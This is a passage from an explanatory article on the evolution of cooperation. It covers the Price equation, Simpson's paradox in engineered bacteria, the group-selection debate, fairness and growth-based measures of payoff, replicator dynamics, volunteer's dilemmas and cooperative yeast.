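George Price published a more general equation in 1970, which biologists use to separate what happens inside groups from what happens between them. Suppose each individual's payoff is its number of offspring, and all offspring are the same type as their parent. The group with four cooperators produces 130 offspring, of which 96 are cooperators, so the cooperators' share falls from 80% to 73.8%. The group with one cooperator produces 70 offspring, of which 6 are cooperators, so the cooperators' share falls from 20% to 8.6%. But 102 of the 200 offspring are cooperators, so their share of the whole population rises from 50% to 51%.

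For groups of equal size, the Price equation is

$$\bar{w}\,\Delta x = \mathrm{Cov}(w_j, x_j) + \mathrm{E}(w_j\,\Delta x_j)$$

Here x_j is the fraction of group j that cooperates, w_j is the average payoff in that group, w̄ is the average payoff in the whole population, Δ is the change from one generation to the next, and E is the average over groups. The covariance is the average over groups of the product of two differences: the group's payoff minus the average payoff, and its share of cooperators minus the average share. It is positive when groups with more cooperators earn more.

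The two groups earn 26 and 14 per member, which is 6 above and 6 below the average of 20. Their shares of cooperators are 0.3 above and 0.3 below the average. Multiplying the two differences gives 1.8 for each group, so the between-group term is 1.8. Each group's payoff per member multiplied by the change in its share of cooperators is –1.6, so the within-group term is –1.6. The two terms add up to 0.2, and dividing by the average payoff of 20 gives the rise of one percentage point in the overall share of cooperators.

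In the 3–2 division, the two groups are so alike that the between-group term is only 0.2, while the within-group term is –2.4. Damore and Gore show that the between-group term is proportional to the variance in the groups' shares of cooperators, which is greatest when every group consists of one type only.

*Price's equation made clear* derives Hamilton's rule from the same equation by instead splitting the change into the effect of an individual's own behaviour and the effect of its partners' behaviour. The two splits for the 4–1 division are as follows.

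| How the change is split | Against cooperators | For cooperators | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within groups and between groups | –1.6 | 1.8 | 0.2 |
| Own behaviour and companions' behaviour | –1.0 | 1.2 | 0.2 |

The second row is the cost of 4 and the benefit of 4.8, each multiplied by 0.25, the variance in cooperation when half the population cooperates. The rows differ because the within-group term uses the gap of 10 between defectors and cooperators in the same group, whereas Hamilton's cost is the 4 that a cooperator would gain by switching to defection.

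### Testing the reversal in bacteria

Chuang, Rivoire and Leibler (2009), in *Simpson's Paradox in a Synthetic Microbial System*, produced the reversal with living organisms. They engineered two strains of the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli*, producers and nonproducers. Producers constantly made a small molecule that passes through cell membranes and switches on a gene for resistance to the antibiotic chloramphenicol. Nonproducers did not make the molecule but could use what the producers released. Producers also made a green fluorescent protein so the researchers could count the two types.

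With the antibiotic present, a pure culture of nonproducers grew more slowly than one of producers. The nonproducers grew faster when the researchers added the molecule, or liquid in which producers had been living, so the molecule was a public good. Making both it and the green protein slowed the producers' growth.

The researchers prepared 12 mixtures that ranged from no producers to all producers, let them grow without the antibiotic, and then diluted each a hundredfold into a medium that contained it. After 12 to 13 hours, the share of producers had fallen within the mixtures by up to roughly ten percentage points, though it barely changed where producers were very rare, because those cultures hardly grew. But the more producers a mixture had at the start, the larger it became (correlation 0.988 over 21 trials). When the researchers pooled equal volumes of the ten cultures that contained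 both types, which they did in 19 of the trials, the overall share of producers had risen by an average of 10.5 percentage points (standard deviation 1.1 points).

The producers would have lost their advantage if the cultures had grown until they ran out of room, because a mixture with 20% producers would then have ended up about as large as one with 80%. The mixtures also had to differ from each other, and in this first experiment the researchers had set up those differences by hand.

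In a second experiment, they left the differences to chance. They diluted a half-and-half mixture until each of 288 small wells received only a few cells, and estimated the average number from how many wells received none. With an average of 2.4 cells, about 9% of wells should be empty. A well that starts with two cells has an even chance of getting two of the same type, while one that starts with 200 will be close to half and half, like every other well. Producers increased overall when the wells started with few enough cells.

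Finally, the researchers repeated the cycle of dilution, growth and pooling with an average of two to three founders per well, this time starting with 10% producers. After five rounds, more than 95% of the bacteria were producers.

Damore and Gore give a simple rule for such cases. If M randomly chosen cells found each group, the assortment in the population is 1/M, because each founder multiplies and its descendants live among copies of themselves. In a large group with a return factor of 3, cooperators need an assortment of about 1/3, so they would earn more on average with two founders per group but not with four.

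Chuang and colleagues then used a similar system to test Hamilton's rule in *Cooperation and Hamilton's rule in a simple synthetic microbial system* (2010). Relatedness, costs and benefits are hard to measure in nature and harder to control. Engineered bacteria let the researchers alter both the difference in growth rate between producers and nonproducers and the effect of the shared molecule on growth. They found that growth did not rise in proportion to the amount of the molecule, which limited how well Hamilton's rule could predict the outcome. The Stanford Encyclopedia's game presents the same difficulty, because no fixed cost and benefit can describe it.

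### Why groups have to remix

The cooperators' advantage is temporary if the two groups of the 4–1 division keep growing without mixing, payoffs are still offspring, and those payoffs still depend on the share of cooperators in a group.

| Round | Cooperators in first group | Cooperators in second group | Cooperators overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 20% | 50% |
| 1 | 74% | 9% | 51% |
| 2 | 66% | 2% | 53% |
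| 3 | 56% | 0.1% | 51% |
| 4 | 45% | 0% | 43% |
| 5 | 32% | 0% | 31% |

The cooperators' overall share rises for two rounds because the first group grows faster than the second. By the third round, the first group holds about 90% of the population, so its faster growth can add little more to that share, while defectors within it continue to outgrow cooperators. *Interactions mediated by a public good transiently increase cooperativity* (2018) reports a similar temporary rise in the soil bacterium *Pseudomonas putida*.

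If the offspring instead mix after each round and form new groups with the same assortment as the old ones, cooperators lead by 0.8 every round and their share keeps rising. Mixing alone is not enough, because if the new groups of five form at random from a large population, p_C equals p_D and defectors lead by 4. In the experiment with 288 wells, pooling the bacteria stopped defectors from taking over the successful groups, and the heavy dilution made the new groups differ from one another.

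Killingback, Bieri and Flatt (2006) modelled a population divided into groups. Members of each group play a public goods game and reproduce according to their payoffs, and some of their offspring move to other groups. Groups with many cooperators grow and send out more migrants, while groups with many defectors shrink. Since group sizes vary, some groups have fewer members than the return factor, and in those groups contributing raises a player's own payoff. Cooperation can therefore recover in small groups and spread from them, even though defectors take over the groups that stay large.

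It is uncertain how often this happens in nature. *Simpson's Paradox, Cooperation and Individuality in Bacterial Biofilms* (2015) reports no evidence of the paradox in *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*, a bacterium that secretes molecules called siderophores to collect iron. The researchers followed producers and cheats inside the small colonies that make up a biofilm, a layer of bacteria attached to a surface. The standard explanation assumes that colony members share the iron equally, but they may not have, because the cheats sat in the interior of the colonies.

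Evidence for the broader idea that assortment favours cooperation is mixed. Simonet and McNally (2021), in *Kin selection explains the evolution of cooperation in the gut microbiota*, compared species of human gut microbes and found that those with higher relatedness had more genes for cooperative behaviour. But *No effect of intraspecific relatedness on public goods cooperation* describes an experiment with siderophores in copper-contaminated compost where the effect of relatedness depended on whether other species were present. When their species was alone, nonproducers grew much faster at low relatedness than at high relatedness. Relatedness made no difference to their growth when the compost's natural microbial community was present, probably because other species also benefited from the siderophores, so it mattered less which members of their own species were nearby.

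### Is this group selection?

Biologists disagree about whether to call this process group selection. Killingback and colleagues held that kin selection could not fully explain the cooperation in their model. Alan Grafen replied in *Detecting kin selection at work using inclusive fitness* that the model falls within inclusive fitness theory, and showed how to calculate the relevant relatedness. He also distinguished inclusive fitness, a method of calculation that works for any kind of assortment, from kin selection, a process in which individuals resemble each other because they share ancestors.

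Philosopher Elliott Sober and biologist David Sloan Wilson defended group selection in *Unto Others* (1998), using Simpson's paradox to explain it. In their model, altruists have fewer offspring on average than selfish members within every group, but more on average across the whole population, because groups with more altruists produce more offspring. On this view, selection between groups favours altruism, while selection within groups opposes it.

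Gardner accepts part of this. He defines group selection as the between-group term of the Price equation, so the 1.8 in the 4–1 division counts as group selection. However, he regards Simpson's paradox as a poor analogy. The arithmetic is the same in both cases, but the causes differ. Women at Berkeley tended to apply to departments with low admission rates, but their applications did not cause those low rates. Groups of altruists do well because they consist of altruists, so there is no misleading third factor to control for.

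He also argues that a group can be subject to selection without being adapted to serve its own interests. Such adaptation would evolve only if there were no selection within the group, as when its members are genetically identical. He does not accept that kin selection is simply group selection among families. His example is a parasitic wasp that lays one male and one female egg in a caterpillar. The brother and sister compete for food, so kin selection can act on how they treat each other. But a male's and a female's reproductive success cannot simply be added together, so it is unclear what the pair's success as a group would mean.

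The two approaches make the same predictions for the same population model, according to *Evolutionarily stable strategy analysis and its links to demography and genetics*. *Altruism Can Proliferate through Population Viscosity despite High Random Gene Flow* recommends using both, and criticises supporters of each for dismissing the other. Its calculations focus on groups when selection is strong and on genes when selection is weak. Damore and Gore think group selection is the more natural description when groups compete directly or have properties that are hard to trace to single members, such as those of multicellular organisms.

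But whether we call this group selection or kin selection matters for weak altruism, in which contributors get back more from their own contribution than they put in. Suppose the return factor is 6, groups of five form at random from a large population, and half of the population cooperates. The Price equation divides the cooperators' advantage into 2.5 from selection between groups and –2 from selection within them, so contributing looks like a sacrifice that group selection rewards. In Hamilton's rule, relatedness is zero and the cost of contributing is –2, which is a net gain to the contributor, so there is no sacrifice to explain.

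## Does the answer depend on how gains are measured?

Yes, either side can come out ahead in the same group, depending on what we count and whom we compare. The rows below use the five-player group with three cooperators and two defectors. In the fairness row, we assume that players dislike unequal payoffs, and in the growth row, that they play many rounds and reinvest everything they have.

| Measure | Comparison | Result |
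|---|---|---|
| Payoff within the group | A defector gets 28, a cooperator 18 | Defectors lead by 10 |
| Gain from switching | A cooperator gets 18 and would get 22 by defecting | Defecting pays 4 more |
| Average payoff of the group | 22 here, 30 if all five cooperate, 10 if all five defect | Cooperation pays more |
| Share of the total | A defector gets 25.5%, a cooperator 16.4% | Defectors lead |
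| Utility that counts fairness | 23.5 for a defector, 15 for a cooperator | Defectors lead, but contributing is best if the other four contribute |
| Long-run growth | 80% a round for both types | A tie, but a cooperator who defected would slow to 20% |

Defectors earn more than cooperators in the same group, but groups with more cooperators earn more than groups with fewer. Suppose the five players are a sales team. A manager who ranks the team's members by earnings finds the two defectors at the top, while a manager who ranks whole teams finds that those with the most cooperators come first. Ann, one of the three cooperators, can't use either ranking to decide what to do, since she can change only her own choice.

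### Number against share

Shares of a total always add up to 100%, so one player can gain share only if another loses it. Each player gets a fifth of 150 when all five cooperate and a fifth of 50 when all five defect. If all five care only about their share, they are no better off when everyone cooperates than when everyone defects, so the game is a contest rather than a social dilemma.

The choice that earns a player more money can also reduce that player's share of the group's total. With a return factor of 6, a defector beside three cooperators would earn 2 more by contributing, but the defector's share would fall from 23% (46 of 200) to 19.2% (48 of 250). Dawes suspected that some participants in experiments try to maximise their lead over the others, even though nearly all experimenters tell them to maximise their own earnings.

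The choice between number and share matters more under evolution, because one round's offspring are the next round's players. In 2011, contributors to LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and decision-making, argued about a game in which the two measures favour opposite choices. An organiser repeatedly picks three agents at random from a large population and replaces them with their offspring. An agent that cooperates gives each of the other two 3 offspring, and an agent that defects gives itself 2. Defecting always adds 2 to an agent's own offspring, but three cooperators have 6 each, while three defectors have 2 each.

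Some of the agents always defect. The others follow timeless decision theory, which tells an agent to choose as if it were also choosing for every other agent that reasons in the same way. All agents can read each other's programs, so they know who reasons alike. *Decision theory paradox answer key* works out what the timeless agents do if each cares only about its own number of children:

- One timeless agent with two defectors would have 0 offspring by cooperating and 2 by defecting, so it defects.
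- Two timeless agents with one defector will both make the same choice. They have 3 offspring each if they cooperate and 2 each if they defect, so they cooperate.
- Three timeless agents have 6 each by cooperating and 2 each by defecting, so they cooperate.

In a group with one defector, the timeless agents' choice is best for their number of offspring and bad for their share.

| The two timeless agents | Each has | The defector has | Their share of the group's offspring |
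|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3 | 8 | 6 of 14 (43%) |
| Defect | 2 | 2 | 4 of 6 (67%) |

In a population split evenly between timeless agents and agents that always defect, both types average 3.5 offspring. When timeless agents are in the majority, defectors average more offspring, so the timeless agents' share falls to half. A third type of agent cooperates only if both partners are of its own type. In an even mixture with defectors, this type would average 3 offspring, fewer than the timeless agents' 3.5, but the defectors would average only 2. According to the answer key, the third type eventually takes over a population that contains all three.

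Whether the timeless agents lost depends on what winning means. *Consequentialism Need Not Be Nearsighted*, by the game's inventor, concludes that they did exactly what the rules required. The rules made them care about their immediate children, but readers judged them by their success many generations later. Agents that cared about distant descendants would refuse to help defectors. They would then have more descendants as well as a larger share of the population, because a population of cooperators multiplies much faster. This holds only if the game lasts long enough and the agents do not care much less about later generations than about earlier ones. It also depends on the prize being offspring. If the prize were utility, a successful defector would not add more defectors to later rounds, and the short-sighted choice would also be best in the long run.

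One commenter on the answer key thought short-sightedness was only part of the explanation, because people who say the timeless agents lost are looking at the ratio of timeless agents to others. By that standard, an agent that leaves one more descendant but ends up in a minority has done worse, even though it did better at its own goal. Another commenter, Douglas Knight, found a gap in the calculation. Even an agent that counts only its own children should care who else is in the population, because its strategy affects which partners it is likely to meet when the organiser finally picks it. The game's inventor accepted this.

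### Payoff against utility

Dawes defined social dilemmas by payoffs, but noted that people whose utilities differ from their payoffs may not face a dilemma at all. Many people would not rob a bank even if they were sure of getting away with it, and many give money to public television although they know their gift makes no difference to the service. They turn down the larger payoff because they also care about other people, social norms or their own conscience. Hardin used "utility" for what a herdsman earns, but a herdsman may care about more than that, so Dawes thought Hardin had not shown that freedom in a commons ruins everyone.

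In another of Dawes's examples, few people would choose $500 for themselves and nothing for a friend over $498 for each of them. The economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt put this kind of preference into a formula in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation* (1999). Players in their model are inequity-averse, which means that they dislike earning less than others and also, usually to a smaller degree, dislike earning more. If player i's payoff is x_i, the player's utility is

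$$U_i = x_i - \frac{\alpha_i}{N-1}\sum_{j\neq i}\max(x_j - x_i,0) - \frac{\beta_i}{N-1}\sum_{j\neq i}\max(x_i - x_j,0)$$

The weight α measures how much the player minds being behind, and β how much the player minds being ahead. Fehr and Schmidt assume that β is at most α and less than 1.

Suppose the other four players in the five-player game contribute. A player who also contributes earns 30, the same as everyone else, so the utility is 30. A player who keeps the money earns 34 while the others earn 24 each, a lead of 10, so the utility is 34 – 10β. Contributing is better if β is above 0.4. In general the threshold is 1 – r/N, the net cost of contributing one unit. In Dawes's example the threshold is only 0.004, because the generous choice costs $2 and removes a lead of $500.

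Ann's position is harder, because only two of her four companions contribute. If she contributes, she earns 18 and is 10 behind two people, so her utility is 18 – 5α. If she keeps her money, she earns 22 and is 10 ahead of two people, so her utility is 22 – 5β. Contributing would be better only if β were larger than α by more than 0.8, but the model doesn't allow β to be larger than α. Two players who care only about money are therefore enough to stop the other three from contributing, however much those three care about fairness. With only one such player, the other four might still contribute, but if α and β are equal, both would have to be above 0.8.

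Fehr and Schmidt estimated from bargaining experiments that about 40% of people have a β of 0.6 and the rest have 0.25 or less. A player with a β of 0.6 contributes only if all the others do. If the estimate is right and groups of five form at random, about one group in a hundred has five such players (0.4⁵ ≈ 0.01). Even these five might all keep their money, since each would do best to keep it if the others did, as in the Assurance game.

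*The True Prisoner's Dilemma*, another LessWrong essay, similarly argues that ordinary people do not truly prefer betraying a silent partner to both staying silent, because they have a sense of fairness and empathy. They may still prefer mutual silence to mutual confession, and mutual confession to being the only one who stays silent. A prisoner with those preferences is also playing an Assurance game, even though the prison sentences are those of a prisoner's dilemma.

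### The revealed-preference reply

Some game theorists think it is a mistake to put money or prison years in the table. On the revealed-preference view, a utility only summarizes what a person would choose. If Ann's utility is higher for one outcome than for another, that means she would choose the first, whatever her reasons. The game theorist Ken Binmore applies this to the prisoner's dilemma in *Playing Fair* (1994). The numbers in the table already include everything the players care about, such as loyalty and guilt. T > R therefore means that a player who knew the partner would cooperate would defect, and P > S means the same for a player who knew the partner would defect. A consistent player who doesn't know what the partner will do must then also defect, so "rational players defect" is true by definition.

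Dawes wrote that the action a person chooses must, by definition, have greater utility than the alternative. But he defined social dilemmas by payoffs, so on his account people can cooperate in one without making a mistake. On Binmore's account, a person who knowingly cooperates shows that the game was not a prisoner's dilemma for them. The two would describe the same fair-minded player differently but agree on what the player will do.

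How we define gains affects which comparisons make sense. Utilities that summarise choices have no common unit between people, since doubling all of Ann's utilities describes the same choices. We can use them to work out whether Ann prefers to switch, but not whether a defector is 10 units ahead of her. Fehr and Schmidt can compare players' utilities only because they measure everyone's in money.

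Under revealed preference, researchers also can't test whether rational players defect in Binmore's prisoner's dilemma, but they can test how often real situations, with real people's preferences, are prisoner's dilemmas. The economist Amartya Sen objected to the idea behind revealed preference in *Rational Fools* (1977). He argued that people's choices don't always show what benefits them, because people sometimes act out of commitment to a principle even when another choice would serve them better.

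### Average against growth

People who play for a long time may care less about their expected payoff than about how fast their wealth grows. The physicist Ole Peters, in *For to withhold is to perish*, explains the difference with a coin toss. Heads adds 50% to a player's wealth and tails removes 40%. A player with $100 has either $150 or $60 after one toss, an average of $105. After two tosses, the player has $225 with probability 1/4, $90 with probability 1/2 and $36 with probability 1/4. The average is $110.25, but three players in four have lost money.

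Over many tosses, heads and tails come up about equally often, and one of each multiplies wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9. So almost every player's wealth eventually shrinks by about 5% a toss, even though expected wealth grows by 5% a toss. Expected wealth keeps rising because a few very lucky players become extremely rich. Wealth in this game isn't ergodic, meaning that the average over many people differs from one person's average over a long time.

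Peters's remedy is for players to toss separately, put their money together and split it equally before the next toss. If one of two players wins and the other loses, they have $150 and $60, and each continues with $105. Nothing multiplies the pooled money, so the return factor is 1, and pooling leaves each player's expected wealth unchanged. But it makes their results less variable. A pair's wealth is multiplied by 1.5 a quarter of the time, by 1.05 half the time and by 0.6 a quarter of the time, so over many tosses it changes by an average factor of

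$$1.5^{1/4}\times 1.05^{1/2}\times 0.6^{1/4} \approx 0.998$$

The same calculation for other group sizes gives the following.

| Players who pool | Long-run growth per toss |
|---|---|
| 1 | –5.1% |
| 2 | –0.2% |
| 3 | 1.6% |
| 5 | 3.0% |
| Very many | 5.0% |

If each player starts with $100, then after 100 tosses a lone player who has had 50 heads has 52 cents, while a member of a pool of five typically has about $1,900. Expected wealth is about $13,150 in both cases.

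Peters and Adamou (2022), in *The ergodicity solution of the cooperation puzzle*, prove the general result for wealth that changes by a random percentage at every moment. If μ is the average rate of change and σ² the variance, expected wealth grows at the rate μ whether or not people pool. One person's long-run growth rate is

$$\text{alone: } \mu - \frac{\sigma^2}{2} \qquad\qquad \text{pooling among } N\text{: } \mu - \frac{\sigma^2}{2N}$$

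With their illustrative values (μ = 0.15 and σ² = 0.2), the rate is 0.05 for an individual alone, 0.10 for a pair and 0.13 for a group of five. They suggest this could explain very early cooperation, such as single cells joining into pairs, where the partners were too simple to divide tasks.

The benefit of pooling depends on the players having different luck. *An evolutionary advantage of cooperation* (Peters and Adamou, 2015), an earlier version of the argument, calculates growth when partners' fortunes are correlated. With a correlation of 0.5, the growth rate in a group of five would be 0.09 instead of 0.13. If everyone's fortunes rise and fall together, as when one drought hits every farm in a valley, pooling has no benefit.

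Growth can reverse the result of the five-player game even when luck plays no part. Suppose cooperators contribute everything they own in every round, defectors contribute nothing, and nobody ever switches. Ann starts with 10 and plays with two cooperators and two defectors.

| Round | Ann's wealth if she always contributes | Ann's wealth if she always keeps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 | 22 |
| 2 | 32.4 | 36.4 |
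| 3 | 58.3 | 53.7 |
| 4 | 105 | 74.4 |
| 5 | 189 | 99.3 |

Ann is richer for the first two rounds if she defects, but from the third round she is richer if she contributes. Her contribution makes three cooperators instead of two, and the cooperators' wealth then grows by 80% a round instead of 20%. The defectors' growth approaches the same rate as the cooperators', because almost all of their new wealth comes from the pot. If Ann contributes, the two defectors always stay richer than she is, with about 2.25 times her wealth in the long run. A lone cooperator would lose 40% a round, so contributing makes Ann richer in the long run only if somebody else contributes too. The comparison also assumes that the others ignore what Ann does.

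### Objections to the growth argument

Peters and Adamou compare people who pool with people who don't, and their cooperators cannot leave the pact. This is like comparing a group whose members earn 30 each with a group whose members earn 10 each, so it doesn't show how a defector inside the pool would do. They also leave out the cost of organising the sharing.

In the coin toss, a winner whose partner has lost can leave with $150 or stay with $105. Expected wealth grows by 5% a toss either way, so by that measure leaving is better forever. Measured by long-run growth, a player alone loses 5.1% of their wealth a toss, while the pair loses only 0.2%. The advantage of leaving therefore typically lasts about seven tosses.

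Fant, Mazzarisi and colleagues (2022), in *Stable cooperation emerges in stochastic multiplicative growth*, note that a benefit from pooling does not explain why anyone would keep sharing. In their model, two partners each choose what fraction of their wealth to share in every period. A player always maximises their own long-run growth by sharing more than the partner does. Sharing works like spreading an investment over two assets, and over time the returns more than make up for what the player gives away. It follows from their formula that someone who shares nothing with a generous partner grows only as fast in the long run as a person alone, because the partner's wealth falls ever further behind and the partner's contributions matter less and less.

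This result depends on a long time horizon. Fant and colleagues simulated populations whose members paired up, shared wealth for a fixed number of periods and then reproduced in proportion to their wealth. Members initially shared 60% of their wealth on average, but this fell to almost nothing when pairings lasted 20 periods and rose to nearly 100% when they lasted 2,000. If sharing is costly, or if good and bad luck tend to last for a while, members share only part of their wealth at the model's equilibrium.

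Yaari and Solomon (2008), in *Cooperation Evolution in Random Multiplicative Environments*, had already considered defectors in a riskier game, where players either double their wealth or lose two thirds of it. At least three players must share for their wealth to grow. If one member of a group of three defects, the wealth of the two who still share declines, and the defector's eventually declines too. In a larger group, the remaining sharers' wealth can keep growing, so a defector may do better than the others in the group. Yaari and Solomon reply that members of this group will still grow their wealth more slowly than members of groups where everyone shares, and will lose out when the groups compete for limited resources. They acknowledge that this resembles group selection. Their argument compares people in different groups, so a defector may still do better than others in the same group.

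The economist Roger Farmer, in *The Peters Paradox*, objects that ergodicity has nothing to do with the coin toss. The gap between the two growth rates comes from Jensen's inequality, which implies that the average of a variable's logarithm is lower than the logarithm of its average. Economists often assume that people's utility is the logarithm of their wealth. A person with this utility would refuse to stake everything on the toss, because doing so would lower their expected utility. Yaari and Solomon also note that maximising expected log wealth gives the same answer as maximising long-run growth. On this view, maximising long-run growth amounts to maximising one particular utility function, and pooling is insurance that cautious people would choose anyway.

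Defenders of Peters's approach accept the mathematical link between growth rates and expected utility. *The time interpretation of expected utility theory* (2018) shows how to rewrite a growth rate as the expected change of some function of wealth. But economists attribute that function to a person's taste for risk, whereas Peters derives it from how wealth changes over time. Under his approach, two equally cautious people in different circumstances might have different functions.

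Farmer also points out that a player can avoid ruin without a partner. In 1956, John Kelly of Bell Labs showed that a gambler's wealth grows fastest if the gambler stakes a fixed fraction of it each time. For Peters's coin toss the best fraction is a quarter, which gives growth of about 0.6% a toss. That is a higher rate than two players get by pooling and staking everything, but lower than three get. Players can also pool and stake less at the same time, and Yaari and Solomon found that the highest growth rate a player can reach rises with the size of the pool.

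In *'Ergodicity Economics' is Pseudoscience*, the economist Alexis Akira Toda (2023) makes the broader complaint that ergodicity economics has so far produced few testable predictions. Vesely and Wengström, in *Increased cooperation in stochastic social dilemmas*, tested a related idea, that people cooperate more under risk because cooperation lets them share it. In laboratory dilemmas without risk, cooperation usually declines from round to round. It did not decline when they added risk, whether the players' luck was independent or correlated. Sharing helps less when luck is correlated, so risk sharing is probably not the reason, although an exploratory analysis suggested that some behaviour late in the game did fit it.

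## What happens to the mixture over time?

If people tend to copy whoever earns more, cooperators become rarer and the whole population becomes poorer. Game theorists usually describe this with the replicator equation, in which a strategy spreads when it earns more than the population average and shrinks when it earns less. Let W_C and W_D be the expected payoffs of cooperators and defectors, and W̄ the average payoff of everyone. The fraction x who cooperate then changes at the rate

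$$\dot{x} = x\,(W_C - \bar{W}) = x(1-x)(W_C - W_D)$$

In a large well-mixed population playing the five-player game, cooperators expect 6 + 24x and defectors 10 + 24x. The difference is always –4, so

$$\dot{x} = -4x(1-x)$$

| Fraction who cooperate | Each cooperator expects | Each defector expects | Average payoff | Rate at which x falls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 27.6 | 31.6 | 28 | 0.36 |
| 0.5 | 18 | 22 | 20 | 1 |
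| 0.1 | 8.4 | 12.4 | 12 | 0.36 |
| 0 | – | 10 | 10 | 0 |

Defectors continue to earn 4 more than cooperators as cooperation declines, but both groups earn less. When only a tenth of the population cooperates, defectors earn 12.4, less than half of what cooperators earned at the start. Each person who switches to defection gains 4 but lowers the earnings of each of four companions by 6. Switchers therefore eventually lose far more from other people's switches than the 4 they gained from their own.

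Hauert and McAvoy derive the equation from two different processes. In the first, people occasionally compare their payoff with that of a random member of the population, and the more the other person earns, the more likely they are to copy that person's choice. Copying changes the mixture only when a cooperator and a defector meet. These meetings are most common when the population is evenly split, so x falls fastest there. In the second process, individuals die at random and those with higher payoffs leave more offspring. Hauert and McAvoy show that the rate of change is then divided by the average payoff, so a poor population changes faster than a rich one.

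In the five-player game, cooperators become rarer if payoffs are numbers of offspring and groups form anew at random in every generation. Their share falls from 90% to 68% after ten generations, to 20% after twenty, and to below 10% after 23.

### When both types persist

Cooperators die out in this game because they earn 4 less than defectors, however rare they are. For both types to persist, they must earn the same at some fraction of cooperators. Cooperators must also earn more than defectors just below that fraction and less just above it, so that the population returns to it after a disturbance. Schelling's curves cross at such a fraction, but here the population reaches it by copying or reproduction instead of by calculation.

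The gap of 4 never changes because each contribution adds the same amount to the pot. Archetti and Scheuring (2011) reviewed the biological evidence in *Game theory of public goods in one-shot social dilemmas without assortment* and knew of no public good that works this way outside laboratory experiments with people. Microbes that secrete an enzyme benefit less and less from each additional dose. The benefits of hunting in groups, nesting together and sounding alarms also level off or appear only once enough animals take part.

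### The volunteer's dilemma

The simplest such case is the volunteer's dilemma, in which one contributor is enough for the whole group. *Volunteer's Dilemma* (Diekmann, 1985) introduced it as a model of situations in which responsibility is so diffuse that nobody acts. Suppose five players start with 10 each, and all five receive 30 if at least one of them gives up the 10. A volunteer always ends up with 30, while a defector ends up with 40 if somebody else volunteers and 10 if nobody does.

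A player whose four companions all defect would earn 30 by volunteering and only 10 by defecting, so defecting isn't dominant and the game is not a social dilemma in Dawes's strict sense. With two players it is a version of Chicken.

In a well-mixed population, all four of a defector's companions are defectors with probability (1 – x)⁴. The two types earn the same when

$$30 = 10 + 30\left[1-(1-x)^4\right], \quad\text{that is, when}\quad (1-x)^4 = \tfrac{1}{3}$$

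which gives x ≈ 0.24. For a cost c, a benefit b and groups of N, the same steps give

$$x^* = 1 - \left(\frac{c}{b}\right)^{1/(N-1)}$$

If fewer than 24% volunteer, defectors end up in groups with no volunteer so often that they average less than 30, and volunteering spreads. Above 24%, they average more than 30 and volunteering declines.

At the equilibrium, defectors still earn 10 more than volunteers in every group that contains both. But a third of the defectors are in groups with no volunteer and earn 10, while the rest earn 40, so defectors average 30. Volunteers also earn 30, because their groups always have at least one volunteer.

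Everyone could earn more than this. The average payoff would be 34 if 49% of the population volunteered, and 38 if each group could agree on a single volunteer. But volunteers would then earn 30 while defectors earned more, so copying the defectors would bring the share of volunteers back down to 24%.

Larger groups make things worse in theory. The table keeps the cost at 10 and the benefit at 30.

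| Group size | Fraction who volunteer | Chance that nobody in the group does |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 67% | 11% |
| 5 | 24% | 25% |
| 20 | 5.6% | 31% |
| 100 | 1.1% | 33% |

People don't follow the equilibrium formula closely. *Fact-Finding in Social Networks* (2025) summarises the experiments: individuals usually do volunteer less in larger groups, but researchers have mostly failed to find that larger groups more often end up without a volunteer. In *Yes, I'll do it*, Kopányi-Peuker (2018) had people play once in groups of 3 to about 100, with two different costs of volunteering. Volunteering did not fall steadily as groups grew, and the higher cost discouraged people only in the smallest groups, whereas the formula predicts both effects at every size. Her participants had no chance to copy anyone, so the formula may still describe populations that have had many rounds to adjust.

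### Thresholds

Many group tasks need more than one contributor. Suppose that the same five players each receive 30 only if at least k of them contribute. A contribution then matters only when exactly k – 1 companions also contribute, so the two types earn the same when the probability of that, multiplied by 30, equals the cost of 10:

$$\binom{4}{k-1}x^{k-1}(1-x)^{5-k} = \frac{1}{3}$$

For k = 2, 3 or 4 the equation has two solutions, and the lower one is a tipping point. A population that starts above it settles at the higher solution, while one that starts below it loses all its cooperators, because they are too rarely in groups that reach the threshold.

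| Contributors needed | Cooperation dies out if it starts below | Otherwise it settles at |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | 24% |
| 2 | 12% | 41% |
| 3 | 38% | 62% |
| 4 | 59% | 88% |
| 5 | 76% | 100% |

With a threshold of three, both types average 25.3 at the stable mixture, compared with 10 if everyone defects. The mixture exists only while the benefit is large enough relative to the cost. The probability that exactly two of four companions contribute is at most 0.375, so if the benefit drops below about 26.7, contributing always lowers a player's expected payoff and cooperators start to disappear. Raising the benefit back to 30 won't restore them if their share has already fallen below 38%. Archetti and Scheuring describe the same one-way collapse in a three-player game with a threshold of two.

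A strict threshold is an idealisation, since real benefits tend to rise along an S-shaped curve. Archetti and Scheuring found that the steepness of the curve barely changes the stable mixture unless the curve is almost a straight line. They conclude that the volunteer's dilemma and its threshold versions are a better general model of public goods than the linear game.

### Diminishing and increasing returns

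Hauert and McAvoy keep the public goods game but let the return factor change with the number of contributors. Suppose it is 7 for a single contributor and falls in equal steps to 4 when all five players contribute. The first player to contribute gains 4, the second gains 1, and the third, fourth and fifth lose 2, 5 and 8. If a fraction x of the population cooperates, a player gains 4 − 12x on average by contributing, so the population settles where a third cooperate. Cooperators and defectors then both earn 26.7 on average, although everyone would earn 40 if all cooperated.

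If the same factors are reversed, rising from 4 for a lone contributor to 7 for five, the first contributor loses 2 and each later one gains more than the one before. A cooperator share of one sixth is then a tipping point, below which cooperators die out and above which they take over. *Emergence of cooperation in nonlinear higher-order public goods games* (2026) also finds both tipping points and stable mixtures in well-mixed populations, with stable mixtures only for a range of intermediate return factors.

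In all these versions a defector still earns 10 more than any cooperator in the same group.

### Yeast that share sugar

Yeast cells face diminishing returns. Gore, Youk and van Oudenaarden (2009) studied baker's yeast, *Saccharomyces cerevisiae*, which prefers simple sugars such as glucose. It can also live on sucrose (table sugar) by making an enzyme that splits it. The enzyme works near the cell wall, outside the part of the cell that uses the sugar. According to *Cooperation and the Fate of Microbial Societies*, a commentary on this line of research, a cell captures only about 1% of the sugar it releases, and the rest drifts away to its neighbours. Making the enzyme also takes energy.

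The researchers created a strain that doesn't make the enzyme and grew it with the normal producers. In most conditions, the two strains converged to a mixture in which both survived.

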